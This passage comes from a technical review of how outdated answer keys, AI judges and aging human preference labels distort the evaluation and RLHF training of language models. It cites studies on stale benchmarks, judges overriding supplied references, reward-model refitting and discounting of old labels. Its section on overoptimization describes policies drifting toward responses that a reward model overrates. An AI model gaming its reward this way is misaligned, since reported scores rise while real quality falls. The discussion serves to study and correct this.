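An outdated answer key can also rank models in the wrong order. Llama-3-8B beat Qwen2.5-14B on time-sensitive questions when scored against BoolQ's stored answers, 66% to 59%, but lost when scored against current answers, 54% to 64%. Both models answered without the passages that BoolQ normally supplies with its questions. Adding the passages moved seven of the eight models toward the stored answers, because the passages often contain the old fact. GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap went from +4 points to −15.

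About one retrieved answer in ten was wrong, so some of the measured drift is retrieval error. The search system could also accept evidence that wasn't the most recent. Some mismatches may come from keys that were wrong from the start rather than outdated. Most of the models were small, and none was a reasoning model. Newer models know more recent facts, so they would probably lose points more often with the same keys.

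### AI judges with outdated knowledge

An AI judge without an answer key has to rely on what it learned in training. *AutoData* (2026), a method for choosing training documents, has Gemini 3 Flash list the factual errors in each document. The instructions define an error as a claim the judge is confident is wrong "based on general knowledge", and exclude statements that used to be true unless they are clearly wrong today. The instructions are less help with true statements about events after the judge's training, which it can mistake for errors.

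Giving the judge a current answer should fix this, as long as the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 AI judges use the reference answer they are given. They took questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one. Each judge then had to use the reference it was given to grade two responses, one matching the original answer and one matching the replacement. For a question about a goalkeeper, a plausible swap used another goalkeeper, while a random swap used any answer of the same type, such as the name of someone who never played football.

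One of the datasets, FreshQA, contains facts that change at different speeds. The judges' accuracy on it was:

| Judge | Random swap, before → after | Plausible swap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% → 64% | 98% → 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% → 70% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98% → 70% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 98% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| GPT-5 | 98% → 95% | 100% → 100% |

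The judges' most common error was rejecting a response that matched the swapped reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's score fell to 50% under random swaps, the same as a judge would get by accepting every response. When Lee and colleagues instead swapped in an answer that the judge believed, the drop almost disappeared. This suggests that the judges understood the task but relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference.

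With stronger instructions, GPT-4o lost 23 points instead of 37 under random swaps on one dataset. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced losses under plausible swaps but often increased them under random ones. Larger models weren't consistently better, though GPT-5 lost no more than 3 points on any dataset.

The artificial swaps probably overstate the danger for facts that really change. A new prime minister is a plausible replacement for the old one, and plausible swaps did much less damage. The judges were also least likely to override the reference on fast-changing facts, perhaps because their confidence in those facts is lower. The risk is greater when a fact was stable for decades and then changed, such as which country has the most people.

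Judges can also be too trusting of what they are given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether AI judges notice that an answer cites a document that has since been replaced. The test used 48 replaced internet standards, whose publisher keeps an exact record of which document replaced which. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new document, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. In some conditions it also saw a line from a record of replacements. For half the standards, the researchers had deleted the replacement from that record, so the line wrongly listed the old document as "in force".

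As a check on overzealous judges, they included 48 correct answers citing an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The results were:

| Judge | Outdated citations caught (of 24): documents only | With "in force" line | With line and a warning that the record is incomplete | False alarms on updated standards (of 48), same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6, 0, 6 |
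| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8, 0, 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9, 4, 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6, 0, 1 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In most of the misses, the judge made no comment even though it had the evidence. Changing the line to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't restore the lost catches. The warning restored them for three judges, but their false alarms returned too. Those judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other in each case.

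When the record was complete, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup in the record would have done the same. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on cases that the record misses. Their test covers a single collection, in which a new standard often repeats the title and abstract of the one it replaces. Replacements that look less like the originals could be harder to spot.

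The judges in one study overrode a supplied answer, while those in the other followed a faulty record. This may be because the swapped answers contradicted something the judges already knew, whereas the replaced standards required judges to work something out from two abstracts. Developers can't assume that a judge will follow a corrected answer key or notice a mistake in one.

### When medical advice and statutes change

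Medical knowledge changes as new trials come in. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected reviews of medical evidence from Cochrane, an organization that updates them when new studies appear. The verdict had changed on 512 of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. In 2011, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, they concluded that the drugs may help, though the benefit may be small.

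Eight language models, answering from memory, gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of these questions. But there were only three possible verdicts, so random guessing would give the outdated one about 33% of the time, and the figure alone can't show whether the models had outdated knowledge or none. Their explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge, because they often cited reviews that were many years old. Vladika and colleagues also searched the training data of one open model and found more mentions of older reviews than of newer ones.

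Giving a model the updated text solves only part of the problem. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models an old clinical recommendation and the updated guideline evidence, and asked for the current recommendation. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of 1,709 revisions, but only 77.9% of its answers included everything that mattered clinically. Common faults were leaving out a condition on who should get the treatment and misstating how strong the recommendation was.

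Few of these failures involved repeating the old advice. The small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. Telling it to prioritize the revision lowered this to 4.3% but didn't significantly increase the share of complete answers. The study tested models that write advice, but a judge grading that advice needs the same skill. A judge that detects only that the guideline changed may approve an answer that recommends the new treatment for the wrong patients.

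In law, the correct answer depends on the date of the events. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote questions about German statutes that changed after the tested models' training. In one of them, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, because since January 1, 2025 the law has no longer required a signed letter. They compared three sources of knowledge on 115 such questions:

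| Source of knowledge | ChatGPT-5.1, correct outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Statutes filtered by date, best version | 83% | 87% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. From memory, neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning for any question.

Prior and colleagues had an AI judge score the answers against reference answers that legal experts had checked. A legal expert independently scored 192 of the answers. The expert and the judge agreed strongly, with a kappa of 0.75 overall (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and 0.82 for the recently amended statutes. An AI judge can therefore grade answers about recent law well if someone supplies the right answers. Supplying them took work, as the experts accepted only 312 of the 697 questions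 and answers that a model generated. Those 312 include the 115.

### Dating the key and looking up the answer

An answer key should record when each answer was true. One of Prior and colleagues' questions concerns a police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge who was available. This was unlawful then but has been lawful since August 24, 2017, so updating the key to today's law would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Web search has a similar weakness. Models with web access scored about 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions about events before late 2014 than on questions about more recent past events.

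Updating a dated answer key by hand takes a lot of work. People update FreshQA this way, which limits how many questions and topics it can cover, according to *DynaQuest* (Lin, Li and Ng, 2025). *DynaQuest* automates the work by comparing old and new versions of Wikipedia's infoboxes, the summary panels beside articles, twice a month. When France's infobox replaced Gabriel Attal with Michel Barnier as prime minister in September 2024, for example, the system wrote a question with the new answer. A language model filters out edits that don't change a fact, such as corrected spellings. The system monitored nearly two million pages and produced between 4,500 and 7,500 questions each half-month.

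The method works for short facts that Wikipedia editors keep in a standard format, but a clinical guideline or a legal argument doesn't fit into an infobox. Errors on Wikipedia also carry over into the answer key.

A grader can also look up the answer at the time of grading. This avoids storing answers that can expire, but every lookup takes time and can fail, so it is most useful for answers that are likely to have changed. Suppose a grader replaced all 11,313 TriviaQA answers using Jiang and colleagues' search system. By their figures, about 93 stored answers were outdated. If the system were wrong as often on stable facts as on changing ones, it would make nearly 1,200 errors. Stable facts are probably easier to look up, but the system would still have to be over 99% accurate to make fewer errors than the stored answers contained. If the grader used it only on the 251 time-sensitive questions,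 the system would make about 26 errors and could correct most of the 93.

In law, the grader's choice of source also matters. The best results in the German study came from using a collection of every version of each statute and excluding versions not in force on the date in question. Germany has no official, machine-readable collection like this, so the researchers used a privately run website. Other fields would need a similar archive.

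### Predicting which facts have expired

A grader can decide what to look up by estimating how long each fact stays true. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small language model to do this, using dated facts from a database and phrases from news stories, such as "a new 12 month contract". If the time between the answering model's training data and the question is longer than the fact should last, the system lowers its confidence in the answer, without anyone having to find the new one.

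The method, which predicts how long a fact will stay true, was tested on questions whose answers people had updated from 2018 to 2021. Nearly half the answers had changed, and one question-answering model's accuracy fell from 36% to 17%. The predicted duration was within three years of the true one for 65% of facts, compared with 11% for a system that always guessed the average. Using the predictions cut the error in the models' confidence by 50% to 60%. It did not make the answers more accurate, because the method only identifies which ones to distrust.

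The method ignores when a fact began. Suppose an official started a four-year term in 2016, and an answer key from 2018 names her. In 2021, the key is only three years old, so the method keeps the answer even though her term ended in 2020. Zhang and Choi acknowledge this problem and say the proper test is whether the start date plus the duration has passed. That requires a start date for every answer, which is one more reason to store dates in the key.

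Other methods assume that facts expire at a constant rate. *HALO* (2025), which removes outdated entries from databases of dated facts, gives each fact a half-life and discards it when its estimated validity falls too low. It assumes that all frequently updated facts share a half-life. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) finds that the constant-rate assumption usually fails. In data from Wikipedia and in clinical records, the longer a fact had lasted, the less likely it was to change soon. For a fact that has lasted ten years, a constant rate can overestimate the chance of change by orders of magnitude, which would cause unnecessary lookups. Chemotherapy drugs were an exception because they follow a fixed schedule, and elected offices with fixed terms may well be another.

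An alternative is to look for signs of outdated knowledge inside the model. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether a fact has changed since the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. They used 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies, and tested the probe on facts left out of its training.

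In six models, the probe scored a changed fact above an unchanged one with a probability between 0.80 and 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Methods based on how confident or truthful the model seemed averaged at most 0.56. A judge told to flag only errors it is sure of may still rely on outdated facts, because a model can be just as confident about them as about current ones.

A simpler competitor needs no access to the model. It estimates the probability that a fact has changed as

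$$1 - e^{-\rho t}$$

where *ρ* is how many times a year the fact used to change and *t* is the number of years since the cutoff. A coaching job that changes hands every two years has *ρ* = 0.5, so after two years the estimate is 63%. On facts that had changed before, this formula scored 0.71 and the probe 0.91. In a simulation that could look up only 20% of the questions, the probe found 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. The simulated lookups always returned the right answer, which real ones don't.

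The probe can't use news the model never read, so it presumably detects signs that a change was likely. The score depends on the model as well as the question. When a new person took a job between two models' training cutoffs, the model with the earlier cutoff nearly always got the higher score on the same question. Elbadry and colleagues don't establish what in the training produces this difference.

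The probe requires access to the model's internal activity and must be trained on a set of dated facts. It was less accurate for facts that rarely appeared with a date in the training data, scoring 0.78 on the rarest quarter and 0.95 on the most common. The largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters, and the study didn't cover law or medicine. The probe also depends on knowing each model's cutoff, which is often unclear. *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used data from different periods. If a model was trained on some text from after its official cutoff, the probe may partly be detecting changes that the training data already covered.

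## Feedback collected on an earlier version of the model

A preference label covers only the two responses that the annotator saw, whereas an answer key can be used to grade any answer to its question, including one from a model built years later. Developers use a reward model to extend preference labels to other responses, which works best when those responses resemble the labeled ones. But training the policy changes what it writes, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything the annotators compared, and its scores can be badly wrong even if every label was right.

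### How correct labels lead to wrong scores

Suppose a model starts out writing summaries of 20 to 60 words. In that range annotators correctly prefer the longer of two summaries, because it covers more of the original text. Beyond 100 words, extra length is padding and the value of a summary falls. A simple reward model that fits a straight line to length could then give these scores:

| Length in words | True value | Reward model's score |
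|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 150 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 12.6 |

This reward model ranks every pair of the original summaries correctly, but it ranks every pair of summaries over 100 words backwards. More labels on short summaries wouldn't help. A more flexible reward model could fit a curve instead of a line, but the labels contain no evidence of where the curve should bend.

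Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the general argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a reward model can't represent people's judgments exactly, fitting it finds the best approximation for the old policy's labeled outputs. A different approximation is usually better for the new policy's outputs. RLHF can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited training and unlimited labels on the old policy's outputs.

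Training also moves the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. With β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy implies that overrating a response by one point multiplies its probability relative to that of an equally good, correctly scored response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Underrated responses become rare, so they don't offset the overrated ones. This happens even if the errors are random. If a reward model scores 100 equally good responses with random errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the highest score is on average about 2.5 points too high.

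Researchers call the result overoptimization. The reward model's scores keep rising while the quality people would see levels off or falls. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy only limits the damage.

### Collecting labels again

The direct remedy is to have annotators compare the new policy's outputs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic did this, updating the reward model and the policy roughly every week with fresh comparisons. Meta did something similar for Llama 2, an open chat model it released in 2023. It collected weekly batches of comparisons between responses from the latest versions of the model, and trained five successive versions with RLHF. Meta's researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly unless developers keep training it on outputs from the newest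 chat model.

Each round of labeling costs money and takes time, and the policy starts moving away from the labeled outputs again as soon as training resumes. Much of the later research is therefore on getting more out of existing labels.

### Giving more weight to the old labels that still apply

A few of the old responses may resemble what the new policy writes. In the summary example, some of the labeled summaries may have run past 100 words by chance. Ackermann and colleagues give the labels on such responses more influence through importance weighting, a standard statistical technique.

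Write *y⁺* for the response that the annotator preferred and *y⁻* for the other one. The reward model's loss on this pair is ℓ = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y⁺*) − *r*(*x*, *y⁻*)), which is small when the Bradley-Terry formula gives the annotator's choice a high probability. Developers want a low average loss on pairs from the new policy, but they have labels only for pairs from the old one. The two averages are related by

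$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+ \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+ \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average over pairs from the policy named below it. Multiplying by *w* converts the old policy's probability of producing a pair into the new policy's. The probability of the prompt and the probability that an annotator prefers *y⁺* appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. If the new policy is four times as likely as the old one to write *y⁺* and half as likely to write *y⁻*, the label counts double.

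The technique requires that the old policy could have produced anything the new one writes. Language models meet this condition in theory, because they give every possible text some probability, but in practice there may be very few relevant labels. If only three of 10,000 labeled pairs contain two summaries over 100 words, the corrected reward model depends heavily on those three judgments. The proven limit on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, developers need roughly four times as many labels for the same guarantee.

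Ideally, developers would refit the reward model after every update to the policy, but that would take far too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead work in rounds:

1. They fit the reward model to the labels as usual and train the policy for *k* updates.
2. They compute each labeled pair's weight under the current policy and refit the reward model.
3. They train the policy for another *k* updates. The penalty now applies to moving away from the policy at the start of this round, because that is where the refitted reward model should be accurate.

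They repeat the last two steps as often as they like. In the main experiments, each round used 100,000 training samples. Much shorter rounds worked worse, possibly because each new round also resets a part of the training algorithm that needs time to become accurate.

To test the method cheaply, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labeled the training pairs, always choosing the response it scored higher, and later judged the finished policies. Every label was therefore right by definition, so any overoptimization had to come from fitting and using the smaller reward model. The table gives the share of outputs that the gold model preferred to a reference response:

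| Task and model | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. In another test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as annotator and judge, and the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra fitting lengthened a training run from 549 to 653 minutes. No humans judged the outputs in any of these experiments.

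In a single run on Pythia 1B, about two thirds of the improvement came from moving the reference point for the penalty, rather than from changing the reward model. Ordinary RLHF scored 59.6%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Ordinary RLHF with a weaker penalty didn't match the full method.

The weights in the language-model experiments were also very mild. Because raw importance weights can vary enormously, the researchers capped the ratio at ten and then raised it to the power 0.001. A label can therefore count at most 0.23% more than one whose pair is equally likely under both policies, and a pair that the new policy is a million times less likely to write still keeps 98.6% of its weight. The probabilities of whole responses can differ between the policies by much larger factors, so the weights aren't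 all equal. But no published ablation refits the reward model with equal weights, so it's unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from the reweighting and how much from refitting alone.

The method also needs the old policy's probability for every labeled response. A company that kept the old model can compute these, but someone using a public dataset often can't, because the responses may come from people or from several models, some of them closed. An earlier method, weighted preference optimization, avoids the problem by using only the new policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this gives the correct weights only if the old policy was equally likely to write every response, which no useful model is. In their six tests, weighted preference optimization did better than unweighted direct preference optimization in three and worse in three.

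### Updating the reward model without asking anyone

Several methods from 2026 go further and update the reward model on the policy's latest outputs during training. None of them collects new human judgments, so the labels for these outputs must come from another source.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's own scores to create new training pairs. The policy writes several responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a new pair, and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one.

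A label that a reward model makes itself can't correct the ranking it came from, because the loss always pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's. If the reward model favors the outdated painkiller limit, the update makes it favor that limit more strongly. Self-made labels can help only indirectly, when training on comparisons the model already gets right improves its scores on similar but harder pairs.

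The results fit this reasoning. Huang and colleagues updated only the reward model's final scoring layer with self-made labels. On a chat benchmark, this raised the win rate of a policy based on Llama 3 8B from 29.5% to 32.0%. On summaries by a smaller model, it lowered the win rate from 75.2% to 67.0%.

Their full method also gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity, and learns during training how to use it. This raised the two win rates to 35.6% and 81.0%. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. When the researchers replaced the internal activity with random noise, the policy did worse than with an ordinary frozen reward model, so the internal activity apparently contains useful information about response quality. Most of that information comes from the policy's earlier training, however, and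 nobody has checked it against what people now think of the new outputs.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, also rely on the reward model's scores but choose the labels more carefully. Their method, SAVE, learns to predict the average score that the policy's responses to a prompt will get. Responses that score above this prediction count as good and those below it as bad. Early in training, the method leaves out responses close to the line. The table shows the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, depending on which policy wrote the new outputs:

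| How the researchers updated the reward model | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on old preference data | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Highest score against lowest | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Above or below the actual average of the group | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

Pairing the highest and lowest scores helped very little here. The researchers think this is probably because both responses are sometimes equally good, but the update widens the gap between them anyway, so the reward model learns to reward superficial differences. SAVE's own improvement is small, at most 1.3 points. Setting the threshold at the group's actual average instead, a seemingly minor change, lowered accuracy by 7.7 points with one policy and 8.7 with the other. The researchers also list the lack of a human preference study as a limitation.

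### When correct labels on new outputs make the reward model worse

In mathematics, a program can label new outputs correctly with almost no effort by checking their final answers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to update a reward model that scores partial solutions. If a finished solution is correct, every partial solution leading up to it gets a positive label. The label shows only that this attempt succeeded from that point, so some steps may still be wrong. As the policy changes, the same partial solution may become more or less likely to lead to a correct answer, so the reward model needs regular updates.

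While training the small model Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers compared a frozen reward model with several ways of updating it. Naive updating quickly reduced the reward model's accuracy toward chance and produced a worse policy than the frozen reward model did, even though the outputs were current and the labels came from a reliable check.

Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to unbalanced labels. On an easy problem, nearly every solution is correct, so a reward model can lower its loss by giving every solution a high score, which is useless for telling good solutions from bad ones.

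They correct for this in two ways. Suppose the policy solves a problem in seven of eight attempts. Each correct solution gets a weight of 1/8, and the incorrect one gets 7/8, so both groups have the same total influence. They also add ln(7/1) = 1.95 to the reward model's score before computing the loss. Apart from a fixed margin, a score of zero then corresponds to a success rate of seven in eight, so the reward model can learn what distinguishes the failed attempt instead of learning that the problem is easy. Either correction alone stabilized training, and the two together worked best.

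Naive updating did less harm on another small model, Qwen3 0.6B. The policy averaged 15.4% on five mathematics benchmarks without the corrections and 16.7% with them, compared with 14.5% when trained on the checker's verdicts alone, without a reward model. Unbalanced updates can therefore still be better than using no reward model, but developers have to monitor the reward model's accuracy during training to know whether they are.

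The checker's verdicts are new information about the policy's outputs, but any human knowledge in them was already in the answer key.

### Reusing human critiques on new outputs

Old human feedback can apply to new outputs if it concerns something that hasn't changed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to act as an AI judge, which reads two responses, writes a critique of them and picks the better one. Checking only whether it picked the right response is a weak test, because there are just two options. Leading AI judges often picked the right response but gave a flawed critique, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 26% of its correct picks.

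For part of the training data, people had written critiques of the same two responses. At each step of training, another language model measures how well the judge's latest critique matches the main points of the human one. A separate reward model called MetaRM learns from these measurements and then scores the judge's critiques on the rest of the data, which has no human critiques.

MetaRM stayed accurate when the researchers updated it throughout training and gradually became less accurate when they didn't. The updates work because the human critiques are about the two responses, which stay the same while the judge's writing changes. In this respect, the critiques are more like an answer key than like preference labels.

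The human critiques also matter for accuracy. The researchers labeled 49 of the AI critiques as sound or unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels 73% of the time on its own, and 92% of the time when it compared the main points with a human critique. Training with MetaRM raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match its seven individual scores.)

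This approach needs detailed feedback, which takes more effort to give than a click on the better response. It also can't add a point that the people missed. If none of them knew that the painkiller limit had changed, a judge that correctly objects to the old limit gets no credit.

### When preferences change

Importance weighting corrects for changes in what the model writes. It assumes that annotators would still make the same choices, which is why their preferences cancel out of the weight. But annotators' preferences can change as they learn new information or as social attitudes shift, and the group of annotators may change too. Ordinary training treats the resulting disagreement between old and new labels as noise and counts all labels equally.

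*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of direct preference optimization that gives older labels less weight. It starts with a Bradley-Terry model in which a response's score, *r*(*x*, *y*, *t*), depends on the time *t* as well as the prompt.

Developers want the scores for the present time *T*, but each label is evidence about the scores at some earlier time. The method makes no assumption about how the scores changed. It treats every label as evidence about the present and trusts it less the older it is. For a label from time *tᵢ*, the weight is γ raised to the power *T* − *tᵢ* − 1, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the present scores then means minimizing

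$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+, T) - r(x_i, y_i^-, T)\big)$$

The next step removes the reward model. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the score gives

$$r(x, y, T) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term with *Z*(*x*) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the sum gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

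$$L(\pi) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)}\right)$$

With γ = 1 this is ordinary direct preference optimization. With a lower γ, each label's effect on the policy shrinks with its age.

At γ = 0.95, the newest label, from time *T* − 1, has a weight of 1. A label 20 steps older has a weight of 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, and one 60 steps older has a weight of 0.05. Suppose developers collected the same number of labels at each of 100 steps, and everyone's preferences reversed after step 80. With equal weights, labels reflecting the old preferences have 80% of the total weight, so the policy learns the old preferences. With γ = 0.95, those labels have only 35% of the weight, so the policy learns the current preferences.

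### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with three datasets in which they created the drift themselves. They measured how often the trained policy's ranking of two responses matched the final preferences.

One dataset used survey answers on global issues, with preferences that shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting kept accuracy above 60%, compared with around 55% for ordinary training. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the change itself, made no meaningful difference.

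In another dataset, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's at step 51, 66 or 81. The researchers also varied how many labels the switch reversed. Ordinary training did worst when the switch was late and reversed most of the labels, because the data then contained few examples of the new preferences. A third dataset switched from preferring helpful responses to preferring safe ones. The gap between discounting and ordinary training reached about 20 points in the hardest cases. The two methods performed about the same when few or no labels changed.

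These experiments show that discounting works when preferences change in the way the method is designed for. They don't show how fast real preferences change, since no dataset contained people's actual judgments from different times. On the helpfulness and safety dataset, the researchers also set γ with a formula that uses the date of the switch. Developers usually don't know that date, or whether there was a switch.

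The theoretical guarantee similarly requires a known limit on the total drift, which is used to set γ. It covers only a simple class of policies. Under this guarantee, halving the error takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many under comparable guarantees for unchanging preferences.

### What discounting throws away

Age is a crude sign that a label is wrong. Suppose annotators once preferred an answer that warned against combining two painkillers with the same ingredient, and another that gave a dose limit that has since changed. The warning is still right and the limit isn't, but if the two labels are equally old, discounting labels by age reduces their weight by the same amount.

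With γ = 0.95 and 100 steps of equally many labels, the older half of the data has only 7% of the total weight. The weighted dataset has about as much random error as 39 steps of equally weighted labels, a number found by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. If nothing has changed, the weighting increases random error as much as discarding about 60% of the data would, for no benefit.

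Down-weighting old labels did no visible harm in Son and colleagues' test without drift, perhaps because enough labels remained. The loss matters more for rare topics. If annotators compared answers about an unusual drug interaction only once, 60 steps ago, that label now has a weight of 0.05 and no newer label replaces it.

Another option is a sharp cutoff, which drops every label older than a certain age. In a small simulation, it eventually reached similar accuracy to gradual discounting if the cutoff was well chosen. Keeping labels longer let in conflicting ones and lowered accuracy, while keeping them for a much shorter time slowed training. Gradual discounting was less sensitive to its setting, and its accuracy stayed above 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

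Discounting older feedback also assumes that the newest judgment should be followed. This is reasonable when annotators have the authority to decide, for example, how a chatbot should handle a political question. When the labels are evidence about a fact, newer judgments may be worse, since a false belief can spread among annotators as easily as a true one.

Discounting old labels separately for each topic would waste less of the feedback. Labels on arithmetic could keep their full weight for years, while labels on drug guidelines would expire when the guidelines change. Developers would need to know how quickly judgments on each topic change. They could find out by having annotators repeat a sample of old comparisons, but a different answer the second time wouldn't show which answer is right, because the annotators may have become more or less accurate in the meantime.

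## How annotators' skill changes while they work

An annotator who repeats a comparison a month later and picks the other response may be tired, or she may have learned something in the meantime. She may also have become stricter without knowing any more or less, or have pasted the second comparison into a chatbot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists annotator drift among the problems of RLHF data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. The right remedy depends on the cause. A tired annotator needs a break and her late labels need checking, but if she has learned something, her early labels are the doubtful ones.

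### Telling the causes apart

Developers have four main measurements. They can slip in items whose answers they know, show some items twice without saying so, record how long each label takes, and compare annotators with one another. In the simplest case, one would expect these patterns:

| Cause | Items with known answers | Hidden repeats | Time per item | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
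| Fatigue | Accuracy falls, then recovers after a break | Answers change in both directions | Often shorter | Falls |
| Learning | Accuracy rises | Answers change toward the right one | Shorter | Rises if others learn too |
| Shifted standard | Clear cases stay right, borderline ones change | Answers change in one direction | About the same | Falls unless everyone shifts together |
| AI does the work | Accuracy moves to the AI's level | Few changes once AI use begins | Suddenly shorter | Rises among people who use the same AI |

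Three of the four causes make annotators faster, so speed alone does little to identify the cause. Hidden repeats show that annotators' judgments have changed, but developers need known answers to tell whether the change was an improvement.

Preference labels rarely have known answers, because people can reasonably prefer different responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared two ways of checking annotators in this situation. One has an expert label some of the same comparisons, and the other uses hidden repeats. They assume that an annotator judges a share *q* of comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. Then

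$$P(\text{same label twice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q\,(1-\delta)}{2}, \qquad P(\text{agrees with expert}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q\,c}{2}$$

Here *δ* is the chance that a careful annotator's second answer is effectively a fresh guess, and *c* measures how strongly the annotator and the expert favor the same response. It is the average of 4(*p* − ½)(*pₑ* − ½), where *p* is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response and *pₑ* is the same probability for the expert.

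In a set of close comparisons where both probabilities are 70%, *c* is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items agrees 56.4% of the time. With *δ* = 0.1, the same two annotators repeat their own labels 95% and 86% of the time. This 9-point gap is far easier to detect than the 1.6-point gap in agreement with the expert. On three of four real preference datasets, Liu and colleagues found that an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator for a reliable verdict, even under optimistic assumptions. They consider that impractical for an annotator who labels 1,000 comparisons a week.

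However, hidden repeats measure how careful annotators are, not how much they know. An annotator who believes the outdated painkiller limit is still correct picks the same wrong answer both times and gets a perfect score on the repeats.

### Decline within a session

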